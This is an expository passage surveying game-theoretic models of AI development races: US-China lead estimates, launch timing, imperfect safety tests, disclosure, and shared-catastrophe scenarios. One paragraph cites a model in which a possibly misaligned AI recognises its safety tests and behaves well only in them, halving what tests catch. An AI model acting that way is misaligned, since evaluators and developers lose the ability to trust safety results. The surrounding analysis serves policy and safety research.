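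The two proposals for restraint differ on enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would break a treaty that had no force behind it, partly because armed forces want the abilities that a moratorium would forbid. Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect, and that fear of the conflict a race would cause may be enough to enforce restraint.

### Does a foreign rival rule out delay?

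The AI industry's most common argument about an outside rival is that American companies can't slow down because Chinese ones won't. Amodei, who calls for a slower pace, makes a limited version of it. He opposes a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Even a rival that never stops rules out a particular delay only if it can arrive before the delay ends. The argument therefore needs estimates of the size of the lead, how soon the rival is likely to close it, and how much the rival's speed depends on the leader's.

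The size of the lead depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones. In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

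Test scores vary even more. In October 2026, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported an analyst's finding that the gap on LiveBench, a general benchmark, had shrunk to 3%, with the best Chinese model scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's best scoring 83.4. A month later, the leading American model had 65 points on another firm's index and the leading Chinese model had 47, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). The gap was wider still in a British and American test of hacking ability in July, in which China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A modeller should use the gap in the ability that makes the outsider dangerous, which may be much larger than the gap in general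 scores.

Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (2026). The article also quotes a specialist who calls the American lead "narrow and fragile". Tom's Hardware reported in November that tighter chip controls and measures against copying could widen the gap to nine months.

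These figures can be used in a version of the launch game measured in months. Suppose that a lone American developer has a system ready to test and that every month of testing adds the same amount to its chance of success. A Chinese rival is equally likely to catch up at any moment between four and ten months from now, which gives Epoch AI's average of seven. Whoever has a working system first takes everything. The developer cannot be overtaken in the first four months, and it should keep testing until month 5, when there is a one-in-six chance that the rival has already caught up. It would therefore complete any testing programme of up to five months and stop a longer one at month 5.

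The calculation so far assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the developer's. If each month the developer waits delays the rival by a fraction of a month, the developer can wait longer.

| Rival's delay for each month the developer waits | Months of testing without risk | Longest testing worth doing (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 20 |

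Chinese developers learn a good deal from American ones. They buy training data that American companies have already made cheaper, adopt proven methods, and train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American companies. The second figure rests partly on a calculation by the think tank IFP, which found that American companies' greater computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months and that distillation closes about half of that gap. The distillation estimate is rough because there is little evidence behind it.

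How a company slows down affects the rival's response. If American laboratories hold finished models back for six more months, Chinese laboratories lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. If the Americans instead limit the computing power they use for research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new defences have cut the data that distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%. Such defences should lengthen the lead and also make the rival less dependent on American releases, so each month of waiting would delay the rival less.

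Theft is an extreme case. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that a lead is illusory if a rival can steal the finished model overnight. A rival that can advance only by stealing will always arrive just after the leader, however fast the leader goes, so the leader gains nothing against it by hurrying but does gain by spending time on security.

Parrack also questions whether losing a few months' lead would mean losing the whole prize. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so it could run about nine times as much AI even if the two countries' models were equally good. He also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. The laboratory could match its competitor's pace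 with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety. If he is right, second place is worth more than in the winner-takes-all calculation, and the developer can wait longer before deploying.

Some reasons for expecting China to catch up quickly are also weak. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but can't turn it into computing power without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, nobody had a clear answer, and without one, the threat of China catching up can be used to justify haste however large the lead is.

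People may also blame the foreign rival for pressure that comes from domestic competitors. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the winner-takes-all launch game, an equally fast domestic rival brings the first launch to time 1/2 even if no outsider can arrive before testing ends. Slowing the foreign rival further would then not change the first launch date.

The argument is weakest against ordinary safety testing. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that such testing would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, including delay and complexity. If 1% more cost meant 1% more time, a year-long project would finish less than four days later. Anthropic's six-week postponement is longer, but it shortens a seven-month lead by only about a fifth, even if Chinese companies don't slow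 down.

The argument is stronger against the extra year or two that Amodei would like for safety research. With a seven-month lead, the United States could slow down by a year and stay ahead only if each month of American delay held China back by at least 0.42 months. For a two-year slowdown, each month would have to hold China back by at least 0.71 months. Amodei tries to avoid relying on such a strong response by seeking coordination with China as well as among companies in democratic countries.

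## Adding safety tests and lessons from a rival's launch

In the launch game, a follower whose rival fails gains an open market but learns nothing about its own system. But competitors often build on the same methods and data, so one company's failure can expose a fault in another's product.

Suppose that, with probability h, both systems share a flaw that testing can't find. A flawed launch always fails, but the follower learns from the failure what is wrong and can repair the flaw and finish testing. In the winner-takes-all game, the first launch still comes when the leader's chance of success, now (1 − h)t, reaches 1/2. A shared flaw delays that launch as much as an equally likely punishment did, to 0.67 if h is 25% and to the end of testing if h is 50%. The delay arises entirely because the follower can learn from the failure and repair the flaw. If it couldn't, both players' chances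 of winning would fall by the same proportion and the launch date would stay at 0.50. When h is above 1/2, following is better than leading at every date, so each player waits for the other to launch and reveal any flaw.

In this model, better tests don't make the first launch any more likely to work, because the players launch sooner and cancel out the whole improvement. If better tests cut the chance of a shared flaw from 25% to 5%, the launch date moves earlier, from 0.67 to 0.53, and the first launch still fails half the time.

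### Two firms, two periods and an imperfect test

Choi and colleagues combine imperfect tests, lessons from a rival's launch and a first-mover advantage in one model. Each of two firms has a system that is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system with the whole market to itself earns 1 per period. An unsafe system costs its owner L in liability, which may cover only part of the harm it does. Payoffs in the second period have weight δ.

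A firm can launch in the first period or wait. A launch reveals by the end of the period whether the system is safe, and a firm whose system proves unsafe withdraws it and causes no further harm. A firm that waits runs a private test, which detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one as unsafe. The firm can then launch in the second period.

The correlation ρ measures how alike the two systems are, from 0, where their risks are independent, to 1, where they are either both safe or both unsafe. Firms that launch in the same period split the market and its profit or liability equally. If only one firm launches in the first period and its system is safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when the other enters.

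The model is interesting only when a single period of deployment loses money on average, meaning 1 − λ is less than λL. Otherwise both firms launch immediately, as they would if they coordinated.

### A race driven by fear of missing out

Take λ = 0.25, L = 4 and δ = 1, with perfect tests and independent risks. Both systems are safe with probability 9/16, and a given firm has the only safe one with probability 3/16.

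If both firms wait, each earns half the market when both systems are safe and all of it when only its own is, for an expected payoff of 9/32 + 3/16 = 0.469. If both launch immediately, the second period is still worth 0.469 to each, because by then they know exactly what the tests would have shown. But each also gets half of a first-period market that loses 0.25 on average, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.125, to 0.344.

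A firm that rushes alone bears the whole first-period loss of 0.25, but it gets k instead of half the market whenever both systems are safe, which is worth 9/16 × (k − 1/2). Rushing alone therefore beats joint waiting only if k exceeds 0.944. If its rival is rushing, a firm that also rushes loses only 0.125 in the first period and avoids being left with 1 − k of the market in the second, so rushing is better than waiting if k exceeds 0.722.

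Between these two values, each firm wants to do what the other does. These are the payoffs at k = 0.8 (A's first, B's second):

| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.469, 0.469 | 0.300, 0.388 |
| **A launches now** | 0.388, 0.300 | 0.344, 0.344 |

It is an equilibrium for both firms to wait, and also for both to launch. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. With these figures, a firm should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 35% likely to wait. Above k = 0.944, launching is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

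If the two systems are perfectly correlated, the thresholds fall to 0.833 and 0.667. Both systems are safe 75% of the time instead of 56%, so the firms compete in the second-period market more often and the larger share is worth more. Similar systems therefore make a race more likely even though they are no riskier.

The fear of missing out depends heavily on how the model treats liability. A second launcher takes half of the first one's customers and half of its expected damages. That fits harm that grows with the number of users, but a single catastrophic accident may cost a firm just as much when it has only half the market. If an unsafe launch cost each firm the full 4 however many customers it had, two firms that rushed together would each expect to lose 0.156, and joining a rival's rush would be a mistake at any market share.

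### What a rival's launch reveals

With imperfect tests, an early launch has some value as an experiment. A lone firm with the same risk and liability expects a payoff of 0.5 from launching at once, because it expects to earn 0.75 from a safe system in each of two periods and to lose 1 in liability. If it waits, it expects β − 0.25, where β is the share of unsafe systems its test catches. It should therefore launch at once unless the test catches at least three in four unsafe systems.

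A firm with a rival can get some of this information without launching. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the test catches half of all unsafe systems. A firm that starts with a 25% risk lowers its estimate to 14% after passing its own test. The estimate then falls to 7% if the firm sees that its rival's system is safe, and rises to 45% if it sees that the system is unsafe. With a liability of 4, launching in the second period is worthwhile only if the risk is below 20%, so the firm launches if its rival's system was safe and stays out if it was unsafe.

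A better test would make the firm less dependent on its rival. If the test caught more than 85% of unsafe systems, the firm would trust a clean result even after seeing its rival fail, so it would have no reason to wait and see how the rival's launch went.

A rival's failure can reveal problems with a firm's own project, but it also leaves more of the market to the firms that remain. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, compared these two effects in the drug industry. Companies were more likely to abandon a project after a competitor dropped a drug based on similar technology than after it dropped one aimed at a similar market, according to MIT Sloan's *How can companies learn from competitors’ R&D failures?* In drug development, at least, what firms learn from a rival's failure can outweigh the benefit of less competition.

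### When each firm waits for the other

The chance to learn from a rival's launch can lead developers to wait instead of race. In one example, λ = 0.25, L = 4 and δ = 1 as before, but the systems are perfectly correlated, the tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps only 55% of the market.

If both firms wait, each expects a payoff of 0.195. Their tests are private, so one firm may launch a system that the other's test has flagged as unsafe. When the systems are unsafe, at least one firm launches anyway 36% of the time. If both launch in the first period, each expects 0.25. They would therefore be better off launching early and withdrawing if something goes wrong.

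But neither firm wants to launch first, because the one that does gets too little of the benefit from what its launch reveals. A firm that launches alone expects 0.163, while its rival learns for certain whether its own system is safe and expects 0.338. Waiting is better whatever the other firm does, so both wait and get 0.195 each. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, except that the selfish choice is to wait. One launch would be enough, since a second identical system reveals nothing new and the two firms together earn 0.5 whether one or both launch.

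Firms can also wait too long when their systems have nothing in common. If the first mover has little advantage and its system will probably fail, a firm may wait, hoping its rival will withdraw and leave it the market. This effect can be small. With a 60% risk, a liability of 1 and an almost equal split, it prevents a jointly profitable early launch only if the firms' tests catch about 79% to 82% of unsafe systems.

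These are errors only from the firms' point of view. In the 80% example, suppose that consumers gain as much as firms do from a safe system. Early launching is best for society only if an unsafe system causes less than about 9.4 in total damage, including the firm's liability of 4. If the damage is greater, the firms' reluctance to go first protects the public. When the two periods count equally and the possible damage is large enough, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if nobody launches in the first period. In that case, any race that lowers the firms' joint profit also harms society, but too little early entry may not.

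### How risk and better tests change the outcome

Choi and colleagues map the general case for L = 1 and δ = 1, where a firm loses as much from an unsafe system as it earns from a safe one. When the risk is below 50%, both firms launch immediately, which is also their best joint choice. Above 50%, competition can cause a race, and at higher risks it can cause too little early entry. At the highest risks, neither firm launches in the first period, whether they compete or coordinate.

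The first boundary depends on the first mover's share. It lies where k = λ/(2 − 2λ), which gives these ranges of risk:

| First mover's share (k) | Race possible | Too little early entry possible | Competition makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50–55% | 55–73% | Above 73% |
| 0.75 | 50–60% | 60–73% | Above 73% |
| 0.9 | 50–64% | 64–73% | Above 73% |

The order arises because a firm that launches alone takes the whole loss if its system is unsafe, but collects the first mover's larger share only if its system is safe and its rival enters. As λ rises, the loss becomes more likely and the larger share less likely. At higher risks, the private reward is therefore too small for either firm to launch first, even when both would gain from an early launch.

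Each error listed as "possible" in the table occurs only for some combinations of test quality and correlation. The table assumes that the firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. If fear of missing out can push them into the worse one, races become much more common and also occur in the middle regime.

Better tests can remove an error or create one. The next table again uses λ = 0.25, L = 4 and perfectly correlated systems. If both firms launch at once, each expects a payoff of 0.25 regardless of test quality, so better tests raise only the value of waiting.

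| Unsafe systems the test catches | Each expects if both wait | Outcome at k = 0.55 | Outcome at k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | One launches early | Both launch early |
| 80% | 0.195 | Nobody does (too few) | Both launch early |
| 90% | 0.28 | Nobody does | Both launch early (a race) |
| 100% | 0.375 | Nobody does | Both or neither |

At k = 0.75, the firms still launch early when the test improves from 80% to 90%, but this is now a mistake because waiting has become the better joint choice and competition prevents it. If the test improves further, they can wait, provided each trusts the other. At k = 0.55, improving the test from 70% to 80% stops a useful experiment, which becomes unnecessary only when the test reaches about 87%.

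These results depend less on firms dividing a fixed market. When Choi and colleagues also let competition lower profits, launching early became less attractive to the firms, both individually and jointly. Its joint appeal fell faster than each firm's incentive to go first, so a race became unavoidable in a wider range of cases.

Test quality may also depend on the system being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI, in which a well-designed test is one the AI can't distinguish from deployment. If an unsafe system recognises half of its tests and behaves well in them, a test that would otherwise catch 90% of unsafe systems catches only 45%. In the lone firm's calculation above, this makes launching a better choice than waiting. A firm that still believed the 90% figure would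 wait, and then trust a clean result far too much.

### When rivals hide bad news

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms learn from what a rival launches, but firms can also learn from a rival's silence. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that compete to be first to invest in the same project, which is either good or bad for all of them. Only the first investor can earn anything, and investing ends the race. While waiting, each firm runs its own trials, which sometimes reveal that the project is bad but can never prove that it is good.

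With some probability, a firm's bad test result becomes public. Otherwise the firm quietly gives up, and its rivals can't tell whether it is still preparing or has found a fault. Being first is then a bad sign, because a firm is more likely to be first if its rivals have found a fault and dropped out. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gives each firm a reason to run its own tests for longer.

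One of the paper's examples has two firms, an even chance that the project is good, and an investment cost of 0.7 for a reward of 1. If the project is bad, each firm finds out at a rate of 0.8 per year, which means about a 55% chance of finding out within a year.

| Bad results that become public | Earliest investment (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.06 |
| 20% | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| All | 0.53 |

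When every bad result becomes public, both firms plan to invest at 0.53 years. Otherwise, each firm picks a random date after the earliest one, so that its rival can't plan to invest just before it does.

Openness doubles the speed of learning, but the firms respond by investing sooner. A firm that invests is always exactly 70% sure that the project is good, the level at which investing breaks even. At every disclosure rate in the table, a firm eventually invests in 43% of bad projects, and the firms expect no profit. Adding firms doesn't change this. Similarly, in the launch game with a shared flaw, better tests changed the launch date but not the failure rate.

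A regulator that fears failures more than the firms do would therefore not improve safety by making them publish their bad results. It might even prefer secrecy, since that would delay bad investments without changing their number.

This equivalence no longer holds if one firm is more open than the other. Suppose one firm in the example publishes every bad result and the other publishes none. The secretive firm learns from both sets of trials, while the open firm learns only from its own and isn't confident enough to invest before 1.06 years. By then the secretive firm is 84% sure, if it has seen no bad result. It expects a profit of 0.086 and the open firm expects none. Their combined profit is still higher than the zero they earn when equally open.

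Openness also becomes more valuable when second place earns some reward, because the firms then have less reason to use every gain in knowledge to launch earlier. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that a regulator should soften winner-takes-all competition before it promotes transparency. If it can't, rules that make all firms more open may reduce the total benefit. In their model, a moderate reward for publishing bad results also seems to work better than a large one, because it makes it more likely that only one of the two firms publishes.

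Their race is an extreme case of Choi and colleagues' setting, in which the risks are identical and the loser gets nothing. It leaves out harm to the public and the possibility of entering after learning from a rival's launch. The warning about silence applies most directly when companies abandon or delay a system without giving a reason.

### If a launch can't be withdrawn

The early launches in Choi and colleagues' model depend on the firm's ability to withdraw an unsafe system. With λ = 0.25 and L = 4, a lone firm that launches at once expects a gain of 0.5 if it can withdraw and a loss of 0.5 if it can't. A firm that can't withdraw would still learn if its system was unsafe, but it couldn't act on that knowledge.

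The race in the two-firm example also disappears if deployment is permanent. If one period of deployment loses money on average, two periods lose more, and a firm does better by waiting and entering only if its test is clean. Imperfect withdrawal can also end the race. In the example with k = 0.8, joining a rival's rush is worth only 0.044 more than waiting. If 9% of the harm, and of the liability for it, continued after withdrawal, that gain would disappear and the only equilibrium would be for both firms to wait. Rushing is therefore worthwhile only because firms can withdraw, much as a second chance after a failed launch brought the launch date forward in the launch game.

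Research on what a social planner should do shows that the source of the information matters too. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models how widely society should adopt AI in each of two periods, when wider adoption makes it more likely to discover a hidden harm. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that there is a 20% chance of damage worth 5 per period, and that both periods count equally. One period of adoption then breaks even on average. If society can reverse adoption, it should adopt AI fully in the first period, because it will learn whether the harm exists and can stop in time. If it can't, it should adopt AI at half the full scale in the first period, which balances the value of learning against the damage it would be unable to undo.

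This argument for moving quickly applies only if the information has to come from real use. If laboratory research can reveal the harm just as well, early adoption has no value as an experiment, and irreversibility is a reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model that situation in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Society learns as time passes, whether or not it adopts the technology, and some industries can't switch back after a disaster. In this model, the best policy is to adopt gradually at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. A technology that grows faster should often be adopted more slowly, because its capacity for harm grows too and a short delay sacrifices little compared with its long-run benefits.

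Applying these results to AI requires asking what the developer can undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, or undo harm that has already happened. Irreversibility discourages a developer from rushing only if it expects the continuing damage to reduce its own payoff. If its losses end when it stops offering the product, it will decide as though the launch were reversible, even when the public can't escape the continuing harm.

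## Adding a disaster that everyone would share

In the launch game so far, a failed launch has hurt only the player who made it. A powerful AI system might instead fail in a way that ruins every competitor, including those who held back. In some models, players wait longer the worse this shared disaster would be, as one might expect, but in others they do not. Much of the disagreement is about what a player's rival will do if the player waits.

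### The launch game with a shared disaster

Suppose that in the winner-takes-all launch game, a failed launch ends the game and each player loses D, on a scale where the prize is worth 1. If the rival is about to launch at time t, a player who launches just before the rival has an expected payoff of t − (1 − t)D, compared with −(1 − t)D for letting the rival go first. Launching first is better by t, whatever the value of D. Both systems are equally well tested, so the risk of disaster is the same whoever launches, and launching first adds a chance of winning the prize.

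If both players planned to wait until time 1, each would have an expected payoff of 1/2. Launching first gives a player more than that only after time (D + 1/2)/(D + 1), which is 0.95 when D is 9. But this is enough to start the undercutting. Each player knows that the other will want to launch shortly before time 1, so each wants to launch before that, and at every earlier date launching first is still better than launching second. The launch date falls to 0, when no system works and disaster is certain. Each player loses D, when waiting would have given each an expected 1/2.

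This collapse happens because the follower can no longer win after the leader fails, just as when a failure destroys the prize. The damage itself doesn't cause it. If a failed launch reduced each player's payoff by D but left the follower free to finish testing and take the prize, the leader would still launch at 1/2, however large D was.

The damage that both players suffer cancels out, so only the difference between their losses affects the launch time. If the leader loses g more than the follower in a disaster, leading and following are worth the same at time g/(1 + g). The launch therefore moves to 0.5 whether the leader loses 10 and the follower 9, or the leader loses 1,001 and the follower 1,000.

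The collapse to time 0 also depends on players being able to launch an instant before a rival. Suppose that testing takes a year and players can launch only once a week. Going first instead of tossing a coin raises a player's expected payoff by t/2, but the extra risk from launching a week sooner now lowers it by (1 + D)/52. The undercutting therefore stops by week 2(1 + D), or never starts if that is week 52 or later.

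| Cost of disaster to each player (D) | A launch is worth more than nothing after | Breaking ranks pays after | Latest stable launch with weekly dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Week 2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Week 4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Week 20 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Week 52 |

With weekly dates, the players can wait longer if the disaster is larger. But when D is 9, the latest equilibrium launch fails 62% of the time. Earlier launches are also equilibria, because a player who expects its rival to launch this week always does better by trying to launch too.

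### Deploying at a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, builds the same cancellation into a continuous-time model of two states racing to AGI. The value of AGI, V, follows geometric Brownian motion, the process that many option-pricing models use for share prices, in which a quantity grows at a steady average rate with random shocks. Deployment costs I. The system is safe with probability π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. If the system is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it's unsafe, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are:

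leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it drops out when the two are set equal. A state prefers leading to following once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The leader expects to gain from deploying only if V also exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the values between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because there a state deploys even though it expects to lose by it.

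For example, let the cost be 1, the chance of a safe system 80% and the follower's share zero. Each state would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than 1.25. If each state would lose 10 in a disaster, deployment is profitable only when AGI is worth more than 3.75. If each would lose 100, that threshold rises to 26.25. The first threshold doesn't depend on the size of the disaster, so the region between the two widens as the disaster gets worse. When AGI is worth 2 and each state would lose 10 in a disaster, the leader expects −1.4 and the follower −2. A planner who counted both states' losses from such a disaster would wait until AGI was worth 6.25.

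Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike preserves the peace, so waiting is worth about zero instead of −(1 − π)D. The harm from disaster then stays in the comparison between striking and waiting, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The contrast depends on what happens after a state decides to wait, because Tan's follower payoff applies once the rival has deployed. If neither state deployed in the example, each would get zero, which is better than leading or following. Deploying at a value of 2 therefore makes sense only if a state expects its rival to deploy almost at once. Tan justifies this expectation by modelling a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default.

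Undercutting can explain why the rival would deploy only if deployment will be profitable at some later date. Suppose that testing in the launch game can never raise the chance of success above 0.8. If D is greater than 4, a launch has a negative expected payoff at every date. Neither player is then tempted to launch at the end, so there is no final launch for the other to undercut. With a disaster this large, never launching becomes an equilibrium even for players who react instantly, although launching at once is still one too.

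The model also gives no deployment date. Weeds derived investment triggers from how a patent's value changed over time, but Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of deployment and do not depend on the random process for V. Tan leaves the optimal timing to later work.

The cancellation also fails when a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. If D is 10 and a state puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the value at which it prefers to lead falls from 1.25 to 0.625. If it puts the rival's chance at 85%, that value rises to 1.875. A larger disaster therefore makes a state hurry if it thinks its rival's system is less safe than its own, and wait if it thinks the rival's is safer. If each state believes its own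 system is safer, both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited accident that convinced everyone a worse one was possible, would do little to slow the race. It would raise the players' estimate of D but wouldn't change their preference for leading unless it led to new rules on who pays for a disaster or who shares the prize.

### Whether restraint is returned

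*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a race whose outcome can depend on how much harm a disaster would do. Each of two countries chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. Each has an even chance of coming first if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with a probability x of less than 1/2. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from disaster.

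Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, the game is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, and a country's payoffs are as follows.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
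| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

The harm from the disaster, c, cancels in the RAND model too if the rival accelerates. A country then suffers c whatever it does, so it should accelerate as well, even if c is enormous. But whereas the rival in Tan's model is about to deploy anyway, the rival in the RAND model may hold back if the country does, and then accelerating would create a danger that didn't exist before.

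Countries also need less trust in each other to hold back when the disaster would be larger. In the RAND model, a country should keep to the baseline if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than the gain from accelerating alone divided by c. In the example, this threshold is 67% when c is 3, 20% when c is 10 and 10% when c is 20. Contrary to Tan's prediction, a warning shot could therefore end a race if it raised both countries' estimates of c and each knew that the other's estimate had risen.

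Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. These returns can cancel the deterrent effect of a large disaster. Suppose that c is 3 in the example and that a country accelerating alone earns 0.5 more per round than it would if both held back. If its rival commits to the baseline, a country then does best to do the same only if the chance of AGI in each round is above one in three. If AGI seems further off, the extra income outweighs a danger that may not materialise for years. The countries can still sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach, provided that they earn more per round when both hold back than when both accelerate, and that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

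American and Chinese AI work accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe. Tan considers this consistent with the suicide region. It would also fit the RAND model if governments thought the disaster unlikely, or if each expected the other to continue, so it does little to settle which model is better.

### Launches that add risk

In the launch game and in Tan's model, a player who moves first replaces its rival's launch with its own, so there is one dangerous launch either way. But if both players go ahead, each project may add its own danger.

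Conitzer (2026) compares the two cases in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, using a game about starting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. A player gains 1 from starting the process, and each process does expected damage r to both players. If the damage from the two processes adds up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the other does. When r is below 1/2, both players start and are better off than if neither had. When r is between 1/2 and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When r is above 1, neither player starts, even if the other has, because it would lose more than it gained.

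If a second process adds no danger, a player whose rival has started loses nothing more by joining in. With r = 3/2, the game is then a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both players do best by holding back together but a player that holds back alone does worst. Conitzer thinks reality is probably somewhere between the two cases. If the second process added half as much danger as the first, players would need to coordinate when r was between 1 and 2. When r was above 2, each would hold back whatever the other did.

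Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Once one lights candles, the other may as well do the same. It seems strange that either would start, and Conitzer's best explanation is habit. The neighbours used to light tiny, harmless candles, and each still expects the other to light candles when only large ones are on sale. Similarly, AI developers may come to expect rapid progress while systems pose little danger, and keep expecting it when systems pose a lot.

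A player's restraint can also reduce the danger by giving a careful project a chance to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. If a racing state wins, its system causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, at a cost C to both states. A pausing state can still win, more slowly, and then there is no catastrophe. Let q be the probability that the rival wins when both choose the same policy. With the paper's earlier symbols (W for the winner's advantage, s for the safety level when racing, and B for the boost from racing alone), a state pauses in reply to a pause if

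C > qW(1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1,

and it pauses even if its rival races if

C > qsW(e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

The table applies these formulas, with C on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Unless stated otherwise, the winner takes all (W = 1) and technological uncertainty σ is 0.1.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if its rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
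| Equal to its rival | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal, with σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal, with W = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Ahead, with a 90% chance | 0 | 0.97 |
| Behind, with a 10% chance | 3.66 | 16.76 |

Two equal states both race if C, the loss from a catastrophe, is below 1.59, and both pause if it's above 8.86. In between, each wants to do what the other does. A high enough C makes it worthwhile for a state to pause even if the other races, because its own choice affects the risk. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12%.

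When one state is far ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races for some values of C. If C is 2, for example, the state with a 90% chance of winning pauses whatever its rival does. The rival then races, which raises its own chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The paper calls this outcome "subversion". Once C is above 3.66, both states pause, and the leader doesn't need to trust the laggard.

The paper interprets σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one state always wins, and a higher σ just makes speed matter less. The table therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a larger role for luck in the race favours restraint. The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't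 give a value of C to compare with the thresholds. A government that comes to take superintelligence more seriously may also raise its estimate of the winner's advantage.

The same three ranges of risk appear when firms can change speed at any time. The two main patterns in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* are steady racing and restraint. Only racing can last at low risk, either can last at intermediate risk, and only restraint can last at high risk.

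### Leaders and laggards who learn by waiting

Waiting has another benefit if it teaches a state how to deploy safely. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state at the top level can deploy without risk. At the middle level it can deploy its most powerful version, a weaker and safer version, or nothing. At the bottom level it has only one version, which is as risky as the most powerful version at the middle level. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

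Since the payoff from disaster is fixed at −1, making disaster worse relative to defeat means lowering e. Lowering e never raises the lowest risk of disaster that the states can reach in equilibrium, so by that measure a worse shared disaster can make this race safer but not more dangerous.

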